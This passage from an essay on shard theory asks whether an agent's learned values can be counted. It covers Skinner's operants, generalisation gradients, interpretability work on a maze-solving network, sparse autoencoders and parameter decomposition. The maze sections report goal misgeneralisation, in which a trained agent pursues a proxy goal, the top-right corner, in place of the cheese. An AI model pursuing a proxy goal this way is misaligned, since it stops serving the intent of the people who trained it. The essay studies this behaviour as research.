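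Skinner called this kind of behaviour an operant. The members of an operant class may look different, but they have the same effect on the world (the lever goes down), and reward strengthens them together. Their triggers don't define them, and *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes Skinner's early statement that "no correlated stimulus can be detected" when an operant occurs. A textbook chapter, *Operant Behavior*, makes a similar point with a bacterium. No single stimulus explains each of its movements, but together they make sense because they take it towards chemicals that attract it.

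The effect that an experimenter rewards need not be the one that defines the animal's habit. Skinner thought that the two were the same for rewarded behaviour, but the psychologist Charles Catania later distinguished them. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* explains that researchers can define a descriptive class by the condition for getting the reward, and a functional class by the behaviour that results. To show that reward has worked, they must show that the responses have the consequence, that they become more frequent when they have it, and that the consequence is the reason. If an experimenter rewards a rat only for forceful presses, gentle presses might well become more frequent too. The rat would then have a broader habit than the rule for giving food suggests.

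Skinner's method still leaves some matters of degree. He conceded that very unusual lever presses don't fully count as presses, and that extinction differs somewhat between a lever in the light and one in the dark. When an experimenter tires out a limb's bending reflex by stimulating one spot, stimulating another spot still produces some response, and Skinner thought this justified speaking of two reflexes. If the experimenter had mixed the two spots at random, the curve would have been reasonably smooth and there would have seemed to be only one reflex, so finer measurement can increase the count.

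This is still a considerable improvement on comparing triggers, because an experiment can show that a proposed unit is wrong. One could similarly give the baby empty pouches until she stops grabbing them, then check whether she still turns round when she believes there is juice behind her. If turning has weakened as much as grabbing, that is a reason to treat them as one unit. If turning is unchanged, there are probably two. Skinner's results suggest that turning will often weaken, but less than grabbing. We would then learn how closely the two habits are connected, but not get a whole number of units.

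Skinner was also wary of everyday names. When a child "hides" from a "dog", neither word refers to a fixed set of movements or stimuli, and a psychologist has to show that the classes they name obey orderly laws before using the words in a science. He did think that an ordinary word creates some presumption that there is a real unit behind it, because the people who use the word are organisms too and respond to much the same features of the world as a child or a dog does. He thought our guesses would be much less reliable for an ant or an amoeba. Names like "juice shard" may therefore be fairly good guesses about a baby and rather worse ones about a neural network.

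### Gradients and discrimination training

In 1956 the psychologists Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured how a habit spreads to new stimuli. They rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a patch of yellowish-green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and then recorded how much the birds pecked at other wavelengths. The birds also pecked at neighbouring wavelengths, but less as the wavelength moved further from 550 nanometres. A page from Tufts University reproduces this result as one of the first generalisation gradients for pigeons.

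Such gradients are usually bell-shaped, according to *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, a review of research on scent training. A wide bell means that the animal has extended what it learned to many similar stimuli, and a steep one means that it discriminates more finely. The invented activations for the pouch and the cup had the same shape, so the assumption that activation is graded has some experimental support. Where the pigeon's habit ends depends on the observer's cut-off, as it did for the baby's pull towards a drink.

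Training can narrow the range of stimuli that produce a response. In discrimination training, the experimenter rewards responses to only one of two stimuli, or pairs only one of them with food. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes how Pavlov taught a dog to distinguish a luminous circle from a luminous square by giving it food after the circle but never after the square. At first the dog salivated at both shapes, but with enough training it salivated only at the circle. The shapes stayed the same throughout, and the dog began to treat them differently because food followed only one of them.

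People's gradients also depend on how they learned. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, participants rated how strongly they expected an unpleasant event as they saw a range of stimuli. The slope of these ratings differed between participants who had trained with a single cue and those who had learned to discriminate between cues. Changing the surroundings had no detectable effect on the slope.

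Another pigeon experiment shows how this could affect a count. All the birds earned food for pecking at 540 and at 580 nanometres. One group was also trained at 560 nanometres, where pecking earned nothing. The birds trained only at the two rewarded wavelengths had a gradient with a peak at each. In the other group, the peaks lay further from 560, and the birds pecked little near it, with their rate of pecking changing more steeply there. Someone who requires a deep dip before counting two habits might therefore count one habit in the birds trained only at the rewarded wavelengths and two in the others, because only the others had learned that pecking at 560 earned nothing.

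The number of divisions also depends on what the experimenter measures. In a study of two-response training, subjects learned to respond in one way to one stimulus and in another way to a second, and were then tested with other stimuli on the same scale. Their choice of response split the scale into two classes with a transition region between them. Their overall rate of responding was the same everywhere and showed no division, while the delay before their first response had two peaks. Choice seems the most relevant measure for shards, since a shard is supposed to influence decisions. Here it gives a count of two, although the transition between the classes is gradual.

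## What did researchers find when they looked for shards in a maze-solving network?

In early 2023, Turner and several collaborators looked for shards in an artificial agent, a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. They could watch its choices, as Guttman and Kalish had watched their pigeons, but they could also edit the network that produced those choices. In March, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues posted the first results on a forum as *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). A paper with the same title, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), followed in October.

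### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The agent comes from research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea of a navigation task with the goal always in the same place came from Evan Hubinger in 2019. Di Langosco's team implemented it by changing an existing maze game so that the cheese was always near the top-right corner during training.

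They trained 15 networks, each with a different region for the cheese, from the single corner square up to the top-right 15 × 15 squares. Turner's team mainly studied the network whose region was 5 × 5. It receives a small colour picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions (the four directions and staying put). It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in a picture and outputs a stack of grids called channels, each a rough map of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. The team made most of its edits there.

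In training, the agent learned to get the cheese almost every time. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes walked competently towards the top-right corner, and occasionally did neither.

### Which mazes send it to the cheese

In some mazes the cheese is on the way to the corner, so you can't tell from the agent's route which one it is pursuing. Mini and colleagues therefore analysed about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often.

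To do better, they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each chosen feature of the maze by a coefficient and adds the results to get a logit for reaching the cheese. Using only three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
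| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. Mini and colleagues trust the signs more than the sizes, because the two distances from the decision square are closely correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate.

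Whether the agent goes after the cheese clearly depends most on how far the cheese is from the corner. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the agent detours four squares to pick up the cheese, and another in which it won't detour two squares because the cheese is further from the corner. In their terms, the cheese shard activates more strongly when the cheese is near the corner, where the agent found all its cheese in training.

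The straight-line distance from the decision square is more interesting theoretically. An agent that wanted cheese as soon as possible would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looked through a wall. Turner had predicted from shard theory that visual closeness would also matter, and the paper concludes that it does. But this is the least secure of the three results. In a second set of 10,000 mazes, the variable did not help in some of the regressions. When Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on 13 of the networks, its coefficient was zero for three and slightly positive for a fourth. The other two coefficients were negative for all 13.

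We can't tell from the regression whether the cheese's influence fades gradually, because a logistic curve is smooth whatever the data. The team also plotted how often the agent found the cheese at each position relative to the corner, and saw a clear but non-linear decline. This plot could still hide abrupt changes, since a sharp boundary that fell in a different place in each maze would look gradual once thousands of mazes were pooled.

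*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), a later study of the same network, examined single mazes with the inner walls removed. It put the cheese in different places and compared the mouse's preferred direction at every square with and without the cheese. The cheese changed that direction a lot at nearby squares and hardly at all at distant ones. Its effect on the network's later layers also shrank with distance, and was much smaller once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

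A simple classifier could tell from the activations of nearly every layer whether there was cheese in the maze, wherever the mouse was, and it was still right 90 percent of the time at the network's final stage. The author had expected something closer to a switch, with this information disappearing from the later layers whenever the mouse was too far away for the cheese to affect its behavior. The influence of the cheese seems to fall steeply without quite reaching zero, so anyone who wants to say where the cheese shard's context ends will need to choose a cut-off, as with the baby's pull towards a drink. Open mazes are unlike those the agent trained in, though, and its behavior may change less abruptly in mazes with walls.

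### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through the channels halfway along the network and noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive numbers moved with it. The team checked the 128 channels by eye and found 11 that behaved like this.

The researchers tested whether these channels affect the agent only through the position of the cheese. While the agent was in one maze, they replaced the numbers in all 11 channels with numbers recorded in another maze. If only the cheese's position matters, this swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 percent when it was somewhere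 else. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, plus a little other information.

The contrast is smaller on another measure. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 percent when its position was random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. The effect was a bit weaker than Turner would have expected, perhaps partly because the average includes many corridors where there is little to decide.

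Mini and colleagues moved the agent's target without moving the cheese. When they set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. To measure this effect, they took the shortest path to each square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the agent would reach the end without a wrong move 1.3 percent of the time with the single-channel edit and 2.6 percent, about twice as often, with the 11-channel edit.

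Retargeting worked best for squares near the route from the bottom-left starting point to the top-right corner. The team roughly guessed that in the largest mazes it would succeed about half the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent of the time for the bottom-right. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more reliably than any of the edits did, so Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they hadn't found.

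### Subtracting cheese and adding the corner

The team's other method edits the whole layer at once. To make a "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at the starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of 32,768 activations. They subtracted this difference at every later step. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and it usually carried on towards the top right. Random changes of a similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent.

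Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one spot in the maze from the network, while adding it only repeats information the network already has. Two further results support this. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, and subtracting it often had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze. The behaviour differed in a few mazes, so this can't be the whole explanation.

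If Grietzer is right, the edit removes something the agent sees rather than something it wants. A reader made a similar objection about channel 55, which might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that aren't motivations. He was happy to call any part of the network "cheese-seeking motivation" if it draws the agent to a place and that place moves when the cheese does. This is a fair point about what motivations are made of, but it doesn't help much with counting them, because several shards could use the same belief about the cheese, like the two that shared a juice detector.

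At the end of March, Turner described a second vector, for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more drawn to the top right when an open path led to the extreme corner of the grid. To make the vector, Turner added such a path to a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. Adding the vector led the agent to the corner in several mazes where it normally stopped at a dead end below. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and a vector made in a small maze could send the agent to the middle of a larger one. Adding 20 times the vector ruined the agent's choices.

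Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner wrote, "I wish I knew why." When he subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, as if the two effects added up.

These findings don't seem to be specific to one network. Turner tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks, and it worked on nearly all of them. The exceptions were the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and the 2 × 2 network, which does so too rarely to give a clear result.

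### Shards found, but how many?

One reader of the March post could not see what it had to do with shard theory. In reply, Turner listed several of the theory's claims, including that an agent has multiple goals and that each goal consists of subshards that can be manipulated separately. He concluded, "So—we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them."

He was a little more cautious when he later explained why he had stopped writing about the theory. One reason was that, before the maze project, he "hadn't even empirically confirmed" his suspicion that "real-world systems develop multiple situational shards". He added that he had since found evidence for it in the maze network. Both remarks are about whether an agent has more than one shard. He doesn't say how many, and the experiments are compatible with at least three answers.

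#### Two shards

The obvious answer is that the agent has one shard for cheese and another for the corner. This explains why it goes to different places in different mazes, and why it can still walk competently towards the corner after it stops pursuing the cheese. It also fits the additive effects of the two vectors. A commenter on the March post pointed out that going to the top-right region can't have been the agent's only goal in training, because it still had to find the cheese once it got there.

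Turner and colleagues say they started with this answer. They expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and wrote off mazes that didn't fit as exceptions, but later came to think that the agent's goals were "richer" than these two. For example, the agent often settles in a dead end well below the corner, which is odd if its goal is to reach the corner. In the open mazes of *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, it clearly preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle it had no obvious preferred direction. The apparent desire for the corner may be partly a collection of habits about walls and corridors.

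The later layers don't divide neatly into parts for the cheese and parts for the corner either. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found channels that correspond to directions. High values in channel 121 make the agent go up, and high values in channel 73 coincide with moving right. At decision squares where channel 73 was high, the agent went right 98 percent of the time, both in mazes like those in training and in unfamiliar ones. When it went right, the cheese was always in that direction in the familiar mazes but only about a third of the time in the unfamiliar ones, where the path to the right otherwise led to the corner.

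The author then put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up is usually a mistake, and set channel 121 to zero. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent. A commenter called this picture, in which many components respond to different inputs and make particular actions more likely, "basically a shard theory picture", and the author agreed. Channel 121 fits the short definition, since it is active in some contexts and influences decisions there. But by that definition it is a shard for going up, which helps the agent reach the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so counting at this layer would not naturally give two shards.

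To show that there are two shards, an experimenter would have to be able to remove either one and leave the other. So far, subtracting the cheese vector has left the corner-seeking, but subtracting the top-right vector hasn't left an agent that only wants cheese. Even the first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any agent that can no longer see the cheese will stop going to it, however many shards it has.

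#### Many subshards

The best evidence for smaller pieces is that the cheese channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has about the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influences the agent only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini also found signs that the rest of the network uses channels 55 and 42 very differently. Grietzer thought of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to its own computation, which encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. This evidence improves on the story of the baby, whose subshards were entirely hypothetical.

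Finding 11 cheese channels doesn't mean the network has 11 cheese subshards. The team picked out the channels by eye, at one layer, and believed there were other cheese circuits elsewhere. In some experiments they used only seven of the 11, which they called the effective channels. The network's designers also chose how many channels it would have. Turner mentions that Di Langosco's team trained a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and that it also learned to get the cheese every time. That network probably doesn't have 11 cheese channels at the same layer, but it may seek cheese just as strongly.

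A better way to count would be to alter each channel separately in many mazes and record the mazes in which this changes the agent's choice. If channels 55 and 88 always matter in the same mazes, they are probably duplicates. If the 11 channels fall into a few groups, each with its own kind of maze, the groups are good candidates for subshards. But the channels may just as well form a continuous series, with each one mattering in slightly different mazes from the next. The number of subshards would then again depend on how different the observer requires them to be.

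#### One graded policy

The agent may instead have a single policy that takes the whole maze into account and favors the cheese more or less strongly. The regression fits this description, since it uses one equation for every maze. A shard theorist can read that equation as a contest, in which the logit is the pull of the cheese minus the pull of the corner, but must then assign each term to one shard or the other. Turner assigns the largest term to the cheese shard, which is weaker when the cheese is far from the corner. One could also assign it to the corner shard, which would then be stronger when the cheese is far away. The predictions would be identical, as they were for the different lists of juice shards.

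Grietzer and Turner considered a rival explanation without shards, in which the agent values being close to the top right, gets a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, prefers earlier rewards, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. They doubted that such a simple utility function would fit the data, but thought it deserved a fair test.

More recent work shows that a single scale can predict most of an agent's preferences between pairs of objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each agent was trained on one such goal or on two in turn. They then put 108 agents that had seen only one object per maze in training into mazes with two. For each agent, they gave every object one score and assumed that the difference between two scores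 was the logit for choosing one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs.

Nothing in the training required such consistent preferences, so this is good evidence that an agent's choices can follow a single ranking. It is less clear that this is evidence against shards. Each pair of objects appeared in 100 episodes, and Brown and Young averaged over them, which removed any effect of how close the objects were. They also modelled each score as a sum of contributions from the object's colour and shape, using ten underlying variables. One could call this a single scale or ten small influences that add up. They chose ten because there were ten colours and shapes, and found that eight worked equally well. As they note, a large enough set of variables could reproduce any agent's behaviour, since one could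 use all the weights of its network.

The internals of another agent give more support to the idea of a single graded mechanism. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network that must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it reaches a gem. The mouse's network has channels for the cheese, but in this network the author found shared channels that responded to all four objects at different levels. In a maze with no locks, the agent normally went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. When the author added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders might have separated the targets if the channels had merely mixed them together, but they showed the same pattern.

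If wanting the blue key and wanting the green key are two levels of one quantity, it is hard to say that the agent has a shard for each. But the mouse's desires for cheese and for the corner might still be separate, because the thesis is about a different network and a task with a fixed order, and edits this large can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter.

To find out, an experimenter would need an edit that stops the mouse from seeking the corner while it can still see the cheese. She could then gradually move the cheese away from the decision square and measure the logit for turning towards it. If there are two separate shards, this logit should fall with distance just as it did before the edit. If one policy weighs the cheese against the corner, the whole curve should change, and the cheese's distance from the corner in particular should matter much less. Subtracting the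 top-right vector, the obvious edit to try, had no effect.

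## Can a trained network be divided into circuits in only one way?

An experimenter who wants to remove the mouse's pull towards the corner has to know which part of the network produces it. If a trained network could be divided into circuits in only one way, she could find the circuits and then count them without relying on contexts.

In 2022 Beren Millidge tried to work out what shards would have to be for this to succeed. He asked why behaviour should split into shards and what it would mean for shards to compete inside a neural network. He described three ways reinforcement might organise a network, which have different consequences for counting shards.

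### Loosely coupled subnetworks or one big circuit

Millidge's best guess was that shards are loosely coupled subnetworks, each of which carries out a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the current situation resembles those in which it earned reward, and the subnetworks compete when the network turns its logits into probabilities. If this is right, counting shards means counting subnetworks. The count is definite if connections are much stronger within subnetworks than between them, just as it is when contexts come in clumps. Millidge also suggested that two shards might form a coalition if the early part of one circuit helped to activate the other. The two would then usually run together and might eventually merge, though probably not at any particular moment.

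The network might instead do most of its sorting on the input side. It would compare the present situation with past ones, choose an action, and then carry out only that action. Millidge called the separate pieces "perceptual shards", since each would interpret the situation in its own way. There could be more perceptual shards than behaviours. A baby might have one circuit that recognises juice by the look of the pouch and another by the sound of the straw, and both could lead to the same grabbing action. The cheese channels in the maze network, which Grietzer compared to perceptual gates, seem closer to this picture than to the first one.

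In the third picture, all the circuits are so tightly coupled that nobody can usefully separate them. Each reward adjusts the whole network, which slightly changes the probability of every option. This gives an uninformative count of one. The agent could still go for juice in some contexts and for the friendly adult in others, so someone who saw only its behavior might well describe two shards.

Millidge thought the evidence was mixed. In Inception V1, a network that recognises images, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, and fur detectors feed into dog detectors. Each later feature depends on many earlier ones, so the network looks like one big circuit. In language models, researchers had isolated circuits for particular jobs, such as continuing a repeated pattern, which looks more like separable parts. But he warned that researchers understood language models less well than Inception,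 and he knew of almost no studies of large networks trained by reinforcement learning.

A reader of Pope and Turner's essay proposed a more definite rule for brains, under which each physically separate memory network is its own shard, with its own miniature model of the world. One shard might hold the memory that licking the juice tasted sweet, and another the occasions when adults taught the child to say "thank you". The rule relies on a hypothesis by Shadlen and Shohamy that people choose by retrieving memories about the value of each option. Someone deciding between an apple and a chocolate bar might recall how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. These memories are in separate networks, which have to take turns to reach the neurons that add up the evidence.

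Physical separation would be a good criterion because it doesn't depend on the observer. It would probably yield many shards. A child with one network for the taste of juice and another for feeling sick after too much of it would have two juice shards, one that encourages drinking juice and one that discourages it. But the reader qualified this by saying that a memory network might be only an important component of a shard, which doesn't settle how many components make up a shard. The rule is also hard to apply to artificial networks, where the same weights usually take part in many computations.

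### Parts that do not line up with neurons

One forum writer argues that there is little point in looking for shards inside a network, but uses "shard" in a sense that has little to do with Pope and Turner's. The writer's shards are things in the world, such as kings and farmers, that split off from some larger whole. Training leaves imprints of these things on a network, and the writer considers the study of weights and activations "pretty doomed" because there is no reason, in the writer's view, for an imprint to be concentrated in one spot.

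The worry about location also applies to learned computations. If the computation that steers an agent towards juice is spread thinly over millions of weights, there may be no part of the network that is the juice shard.

A commenter replied that this only rules out finding the imprint in particular neurons or individual weights. One would have to describe the weights differently, so that the divisions fall between the natural parts of the algorithm the network has learned. These divisions could exist even if they don't line up with neurons or layers.

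For example, a small network could have two neurons, with activations a and b, and compute a logit of a + b for juice and a − b for the friendly adult. Removing either neuron changes both logits, so neither neuron controls only one option. But lowering both a and b by 1 lowers the juice logit by 2 and leaves the adult logit unchanged, while lowering a by 1 and raising b by 1 lowers the adult logit by 2 and leaves the juice logit unchanged. Each option therefore has its own control, made of a combination of the two neurons, and an experimenter who looked at one neuron at a time would miss both controls.

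Another commenter gave a reason to expect parts like these. If many of a network's later inferences depend on whether a certain situation holds, training should favour one shared feature over many redundant, incomplete copies. The post's author believed instead that networks work through many independent fragments. Researchers can investigate this question, and Pope's suspicion that deep networks behave like ensembles gives the author's view some support.

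The reply gives good reason to think that a division can exist without being visible in the neurons, but it doesn't show that only one such division exists. To show that, one would want a method that can find the parts even if their number isn't set in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders and the size of the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are often used to look for parts of a network that are spread over many neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the method finds "canonical" units, meaning units that form a unique and complete list and cannot be divided further. A definite count of shards would need a list with much the same properties.

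The method works as follows:

1. The researcher runs a language model on a large amount of text and records the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds some constants and sets negative results to zero. This produces m numbers, f₁ to fₘ, most of which should be zero. Each of the m places is a latent.
3. A decoder gives each latent a fixed direction, d, and rebuilds the activations as a sum, x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ, plus a constant.
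4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and S(f) is a penalty for having many active latents.

The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty, and m, the size of the dictionary, before training starts.

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one early case, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three: one responded to letters, one to digits and one to ordinary characters encoded in base64.

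The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn a separate latent for each combination of features. Suppose the baby's network represents three drinks and three containers. Six latents are enough to describe any drink in any container, but apple juice in a pouch activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one, so an autoencoder with enough latents can lower its penalty by learning all nine. With ten drinks and ten containers, it could learn 100 latents where 20 would be enough. Someone who treated each latent as a subshard could then count 100 subshards in a network that used only 20.

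To see what larger autoencoders add, Leask and colleagues trained eight of them on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with sizes ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They "stitched" latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If an added latent improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, it carried new information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller autoencoder was probably representing the same thing twice, so they replaced its matching latents with the new one instead.

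Both kinds turned up. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. The smallest autoencoder's set of latents was therefore incomplete as well as coarse.

It isn't clear that any of the dictionaries is complete. The error fell from 2.72 with the smallest to 1.14 with the largest, and the last doubling in size still reduced it by about 6 percent. With the same penalty throughout, the average number of latents active at once hardly changed, from 42.4 with 3,072 latents to 43.9 with 98,304. The number of latents active on a typical token is therefore fairly stable, but the researcher mostly determines how many the dictionary contains.

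Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents of a large autoencoder divide further. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 "meta-latents", to rebuild the 49,152 latent directions the first had learned. On average, it used four meta-latents for each original latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

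This is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but the pieces accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation among the directions. The network's representation of Einstein may therefore include something these pieces don't capture. There is also no more reason to treat the meta-latents as the final units than the original latents, since the researchers chose how many meta-latents there would be. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise people to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

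### Dividing up the weights

Shards are supposed to be computations in a network, while activations are the results of those computations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes, in describing this line of research, that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. Reinforcement also acts on the weights, so dividing the weights might match what shard theorists have in mind better than dividing the activations.

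Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists of the same length that add up to it. These lists are the components. A component can include a little of every weight, so it need not line up with neurons or layers. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, helped to develop the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). He explained its three aims on AXRP to Filan, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*:

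- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. APD measures this by rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output, and a matrix of higher rank does more.

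Without the third aim, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other aims. The shortest list of juice shards had the same problem, because nothing limited how complicated a shard could be. Parameter decomposition limits how complicated a component can be, but someone has to decide how to balance that limit against the other aims.

Filan tested the idea on a car. Whenever a car is moving, the angle of the steering wheel matters and the speedometer is running, so he worried that the method would treat them as one component. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the aim is only to get from A to B at any speed, removing the speedometer changes little. The brakes are easier to separate, because removing them makes no difference on a stretch of road where the driver doesn't brake. Sharkey agreed with Filan that one needs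 to examine all the cases in which one mechanism might matter without the other. The always-active shards for juice and family resemble the steering wheel and the speedometer, so a method that looks for parts used on different occasions would probably merge them too, unless the inputs included a case where only one was used.

Sharkey was open to changing parts of APD. He wanted to replace its way of estimating how much a component matters, which measures the effect of a tiny change and can badly misjudge the effect of removing the component. He was also open to other definitions of simplicity, since the existing one gives layers a special status. And he hoped to get rid of k, the number of components that the researcher allows to be active per input. He thought the fundamental part was splitting the weights into directions, which are lists of changes to all the weights at once. He considered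 requiring these directions to add up to the original weights a powerful approach, but not necessarily the only one.

He also hadn't decided whether networks have a true decomposition. Someone who builds a toy network can say which parts they put in, but another description with more parts might be just as accurate. We might prefer the builder's description only because it is shorter. If so, the "right" number of parts depends on both the network and our preference for short explanations.

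#### What the method recovers in toy networks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) later removed k in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents and trained small helper networks to predict each piece's importance, g, for a given input. They multiplied every piece by a random number between g and 1 and required the network's output to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 is left unchanged, while a piece with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount, even to zero. Because training also pushes every g towards 0, a piece should end up with a high importance only if shrinking it would change the network's output.

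This worked very well on a toy network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Of the 20 subcomponents available, the method used five, one for each input, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. When the researchers inserted an extra matrix of rank two, they found two more subcomponents, as expected. Unlike this method, a sparse autoencoder might have used the spare subcomponents to split the network further.

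Another toy network, which used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, was harder to interpret. APD had divided its output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. The newer method found 50 subcomponents that always acted together, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as a single component of rank 50. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. But they hadn't known beforehand which answer was correct, so this example can't independently confirm the newer method. When they made the penalty on importance too strong, the newer method also split the matrix into roughly one piece per function.

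Choosing a penalty still differs from choosing a dictionary size arbitrarily. The pieces reproduced the network's output much less accurately with the stronger penalty, which is a reason to reject that setting. A researcher can therefore rule out some counts, even if several remain.

#### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor to this method to a whole language model, though a small one with 67 million weights. They made the test stricter by searching for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would do the most damage. Training then adjusts the subcomponents so that removing even that combination does little harm. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents and found that the model used about 205 of them per token.

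They also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is probably the best evidence so far that the number of parts can be a property of the network itself.

But the number depends on what "in use" means. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 counts pieces that activate at least once per million tokens. Elsewhere, Bushnaq and colleagues count every piece whose average importance is above one in a million, which gives 9,972 for the main run. They report that ranking pieces by average importance typically reveals a sharp gap between live and dead ones, so this second cut-off may be less arbitrary than it seems. Someone who wanted a single number would still need to justify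 measuring average importance.

The pieces can also differ between runs even when their number is stable. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart, the average similarity was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 before training. A surveyor needs exactly two axes to give every position on a flat floor, but can turn the axes to any angle. The 50 subcomponents in the toy network's output matrix similarly have to add up to the whole matrix but can point in many different directions. Bushnaq and colleagues think a language model may also have a whole space of equally good decompositions.

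Their results do support the idea that useful parts need not follow the network's visible structure. Language models have attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and researchers often study one head at a time. Most of the subcomponents in the attention layers were spread over several heads. Removing one subcomponent greatly reduced the heads' attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had very little effect. So this subcomponent was a useful part of the network, but someone who examined each head separately would have found only pieces of it.

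Even an exact count of subcomponents would be closer to a count of subshards than of shards. For example, the researchers found six subcomponents in one matrix that activate specifically on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When they edited only one of the six, the model began to predict surprised faces. One could call the six subcomponents a single emoticon part with six pieces or six separate emoticon parts, and the result of the edit fits both descriptions equally well.

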